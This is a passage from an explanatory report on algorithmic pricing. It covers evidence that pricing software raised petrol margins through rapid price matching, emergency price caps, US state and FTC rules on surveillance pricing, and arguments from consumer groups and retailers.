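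Adopting algorithmic pricing raised stations' margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, according to Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The published paper, which has the same title, finds that only stations with local competitors gained. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 per cent compared with areas where none had. A station that used to earn 8 cents a litre would then earn about 11.2 cents, or about €1.60 more on a 50-litre tank.

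The researchers think the software weakened competition, because stations without a local rival did not gain, as they should have if the software had simply become better at forecasting demand. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

Faster price cuts can lead to higher prices because a shop gains less from cutting its price when its rival quickly does the same. In the earlier example of two competing shops, each earns $1,536 a week when both charge $16. If one cuts its price to $12, it earns $1,632 a week until the other matches it, and then $1,440. If the rival takes a week to respond, the first shop gains $96 before its weekly earnings fall below $1,536. If the rival's software responds within minutes, the first shop gains almost nothing,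 so neither shop cuts its price.

Chen and colleagues recommended that people match a rival's lower price as a safeguard when pricing software ignores competitors. This works for one shop whose price is too high, but if every shop is known to match immediately, the rule can keep all their prices up.

A manager approving prices would probably miss this, because each matched price cut looks like vigorous competition and a rising margin looks like success. To notice it, the manager would have to know how rivals' systems respond and compare margins with those in similar areas where not every station uses the software. In many cases, no one may be approving prices, since the software's developers state that a large majority of users let it run without human intervention.

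Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software firms. In most countries, competition law would not prohibit a company from adopting such software on its own, because tacit collusion involves no agreement. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish rivals for cutting prices. Retailers could usefully run the same test before buying the software. The findings on petrol may not fully apply to other shops, because German petrol prices are public in real time and the fuel is much the same everywhere.

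### Price rises in emergencies

In an emergency, software can raise prices just when customers have the least choice. Adulyasak and colleagues noted that people bought hand sanitiser at unprecedented prices early in the pandemic. The shelf-label study is somewhat reassuring about ordinary grocery shops, since the one chain it covers didn't adjust its prices to local weather, but it has no separate results for declared emergencies.

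US states often restrict price rises once officials declare an emergency or market disruption. In Connecticut, for example, disruption in the wholesale petrol market triggered a ban on "unconscionably excessive" petrol prices from 16 September to 16 October 2026, according to a notice on the Connecticut Attorney General's page *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). Some states set a numerical limit instead. California generally limits the prices of many essential goods to 10 per cent above the earlier price, with allowances for higher costs.

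Software can enforce a 10 per cent limit as a guardrail. If a storm raises demand for the $13 product to 300 − 10*p*, the software will recommend $18, but the guardrail will hold the price at $14.30. A limit on "unconscionably excessive" prices is harder to program, so a person has to judge what the phrase means for each product.

Price increases during an emergency are the harm in this section that a person approving prices is most likely to notice, because the price rises for everyone and the reviewer may know about a storm before the software detects it. But the reviewer has to compare the new price with the right earlier one. Four weekly increases of 9 per cent raise the price of a $13 product to $18.35 without triggering a rule that flags weekly changes above 10 per cent. During an emergency, the rule should compare each price with the last one before the emergency began.

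The dashboard will correctly show that $18 earns more than $13, so the reviewer has to know that the law, or the company's own policy, overrides the profit forecast. Someone also has to tell the software when the emergency starts and ends, and which places it covers.

### What the new laws restrict

ABC News reports that legislators in at least 30 US states considered bills on pricing in 2026. Most of the measures below restrict algorithmic pricing only when it uses personal data.

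| Where | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Restricts the use of personal data to set grocery prices | Enacted |
| Connecticut | Limits surveillance pricing and requires disclosure | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut, second act | Bars retailers from customising prices with personal data | Signed in June 2026 |
| New Jersey | Bans grocery prices based on personal data and freezes new electronic labels for a year | Signed in July 2026 |
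| New York State | Requires a notice on prices that an algorithm sets with personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Would ban surveillance pricing | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 and sent to the governor |
| New York City | Would ban surveillance pricing in the city | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Would treat undisclosed personalised pricing as potentially unlawful | Proposed in August 2026 |

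Maryland passed the first law of this kind, which applies to groceries according to Gadget Review's *Majority Of Americans Want Surveillance Pricing Banned*. Connecticut followed with two acts. The attorney general's summary covers the first, and *Connecticut becomes second state to regulate dynamic pricing* (Silverstein, 2026) covers the second. Despite the headline, the second act restricts personalised pricing rather than dynamic pricing, so a retailer can still change a price over time for everyone.

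New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act covers data collected online and data that shops collect through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also froze new digital shelf labels for one year. In October, the Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026) listed Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut as states that had recently enacted restrictions.

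New York's disclosure law requires companies to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Instacart with concerns about its compliance. According to Consumer Reports, she complained that Instacart had put its disclosures on a page that customers could reach only by clicking on fine print.

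The One Fair Price Act would go further and ban the practice. According to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), the bill covers prices set "completely or in part" by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer customers different prices. Under that wording, a retailer couldn't escape the ban by having a manager approve each price. The legislature left electronic labels legal, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*. When the bill went to Governor Kathy Hochul in June, Clark Hill wrote in *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) that she was unlikely to act before the November election. New York City's council has since passed its own ban, over objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*).

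These laws might not have prevented the Instacart tests that prompted much of the anger. If Instacart chose prices at random, it wasn't using personal data to decide who should pay more. A regulator could argue that the app must use an account or device to remember which price to show, and New York's bill counts data linked to a device as personal. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument. The petrol stations are a clearer case because their software needs no information about individual customers.

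### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 on 19 August 2026 to invite comments on its proposed policy, and the comment period closed on 18 September. ABC News still described the policy as a proposal a month later.

According to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC acknowledges that it can't prohibit personalised pricing in every context. It argues that shoppers reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at the same place and time, so a retailer that personalises a price without clearly disclosing this may be deceiving them. The retailer would have to explain the basis for the price and the type of data it used. The FTC also argues that collecting or using personal data for personalised pricing without disclosure or consent can be unlawful in itself.

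A policy statement explains how the agency intends to apply existing law, so it doesn't create a new ban like New Jersey's. The agency's statement would require more detail than New York's notice. A shopper who reads that a price reflects past purchases on the same account can log out and compare prices, or correct a mistake in the data. A notice that mentions only an algorithm and personal data is less useful to the shopper.

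It is also unclear whether the proposed policy would cover the Instacart tests. They clearly broke the expectation that everyone sees the same price, but the policy defines personalised pricing as setting a price by analysing a consumer's data, and the tests set prices at random. An undisclosed random price might still be deceptive under the agency's general powers, but this policy wouldn't settle that question.

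### Consumer groups and retailers

Consumer groups argue that hidden price differences make it impossible to compare shops or plan a budget. Groundwork Collaborative doubts that New York's notice helps much, because it doesn't tell shoppers which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered their price. That objection is strong, particularly when shoppers need groceries the same day and have no other shop nearby.

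Some groups also want to stop the technology before shops misuse it. Gadget Review reports that a poll for a food workers' union found that 67 per cent of Americans favoured banning digital price tags in grocery shops. Unions oppose the labels, and the poll measures people's fears rather than what shops have done. On the evidence from the 114 stores, a freeze on labels would prevent very little surge pricing, and it would slow the markdowns that Stamatopoulos describes. Supporters of a freeze can answer that delaying the labels is easier than removing them later.

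Retailers such as Walmart, which promises to price the product and not the person, say critics misunderstand how their pricing tools work. Instacart argued that shops have always tested prices and that its tests helped retailers keep essential items affordable. Decodo, a web data company, said in an Associated Press story that about half of the US price changes it recorded in 2025 were decreases. That count doesn't show whether customers paid less overall, because the increases may have been larger or on more popular products.

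The retailers' best argument is that a ban covering every personal discount would prevent some sales that benefit both the shopper and the shop. Suppose one shopper would pay up to $18 for the $13 product and another at most $12. At $13, only the first buys it. If the shop sends the second a $2 coupon, that shopper gets the product for $11, the shop earns another $5, and nobody pays more. New York's bill exempts genuine discounts to allow such sales.

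But a retailer could also raise the posted price to $15 and send a $2 coupon to everyone except the first shopper. That shopper would pay $2 more than before, while everyone else would still pay $13. Formally, this is also a personal discount. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator would need to know what the shop charged before it introduced the coupons. The varying "original" prices in the Instacart audit suggest that the crossed-out price on the screen is a poor guide to that earlier price.

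The two sides also disagree about who should enforce the rules. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) urged Governor Hochul to reject exemptions for particular industries and to restore people's right to sue, which legislators had removed from the bill before passing it. Businesses have reason to fear lawsuits over honest mistakes, but if only regulators can sue, enforcement depends on whether they have the time and data to find violations. An 80-cent difference on a box of eggs is too small for most people to take to court alone, and a shopper who sees only one price cannot know about it.
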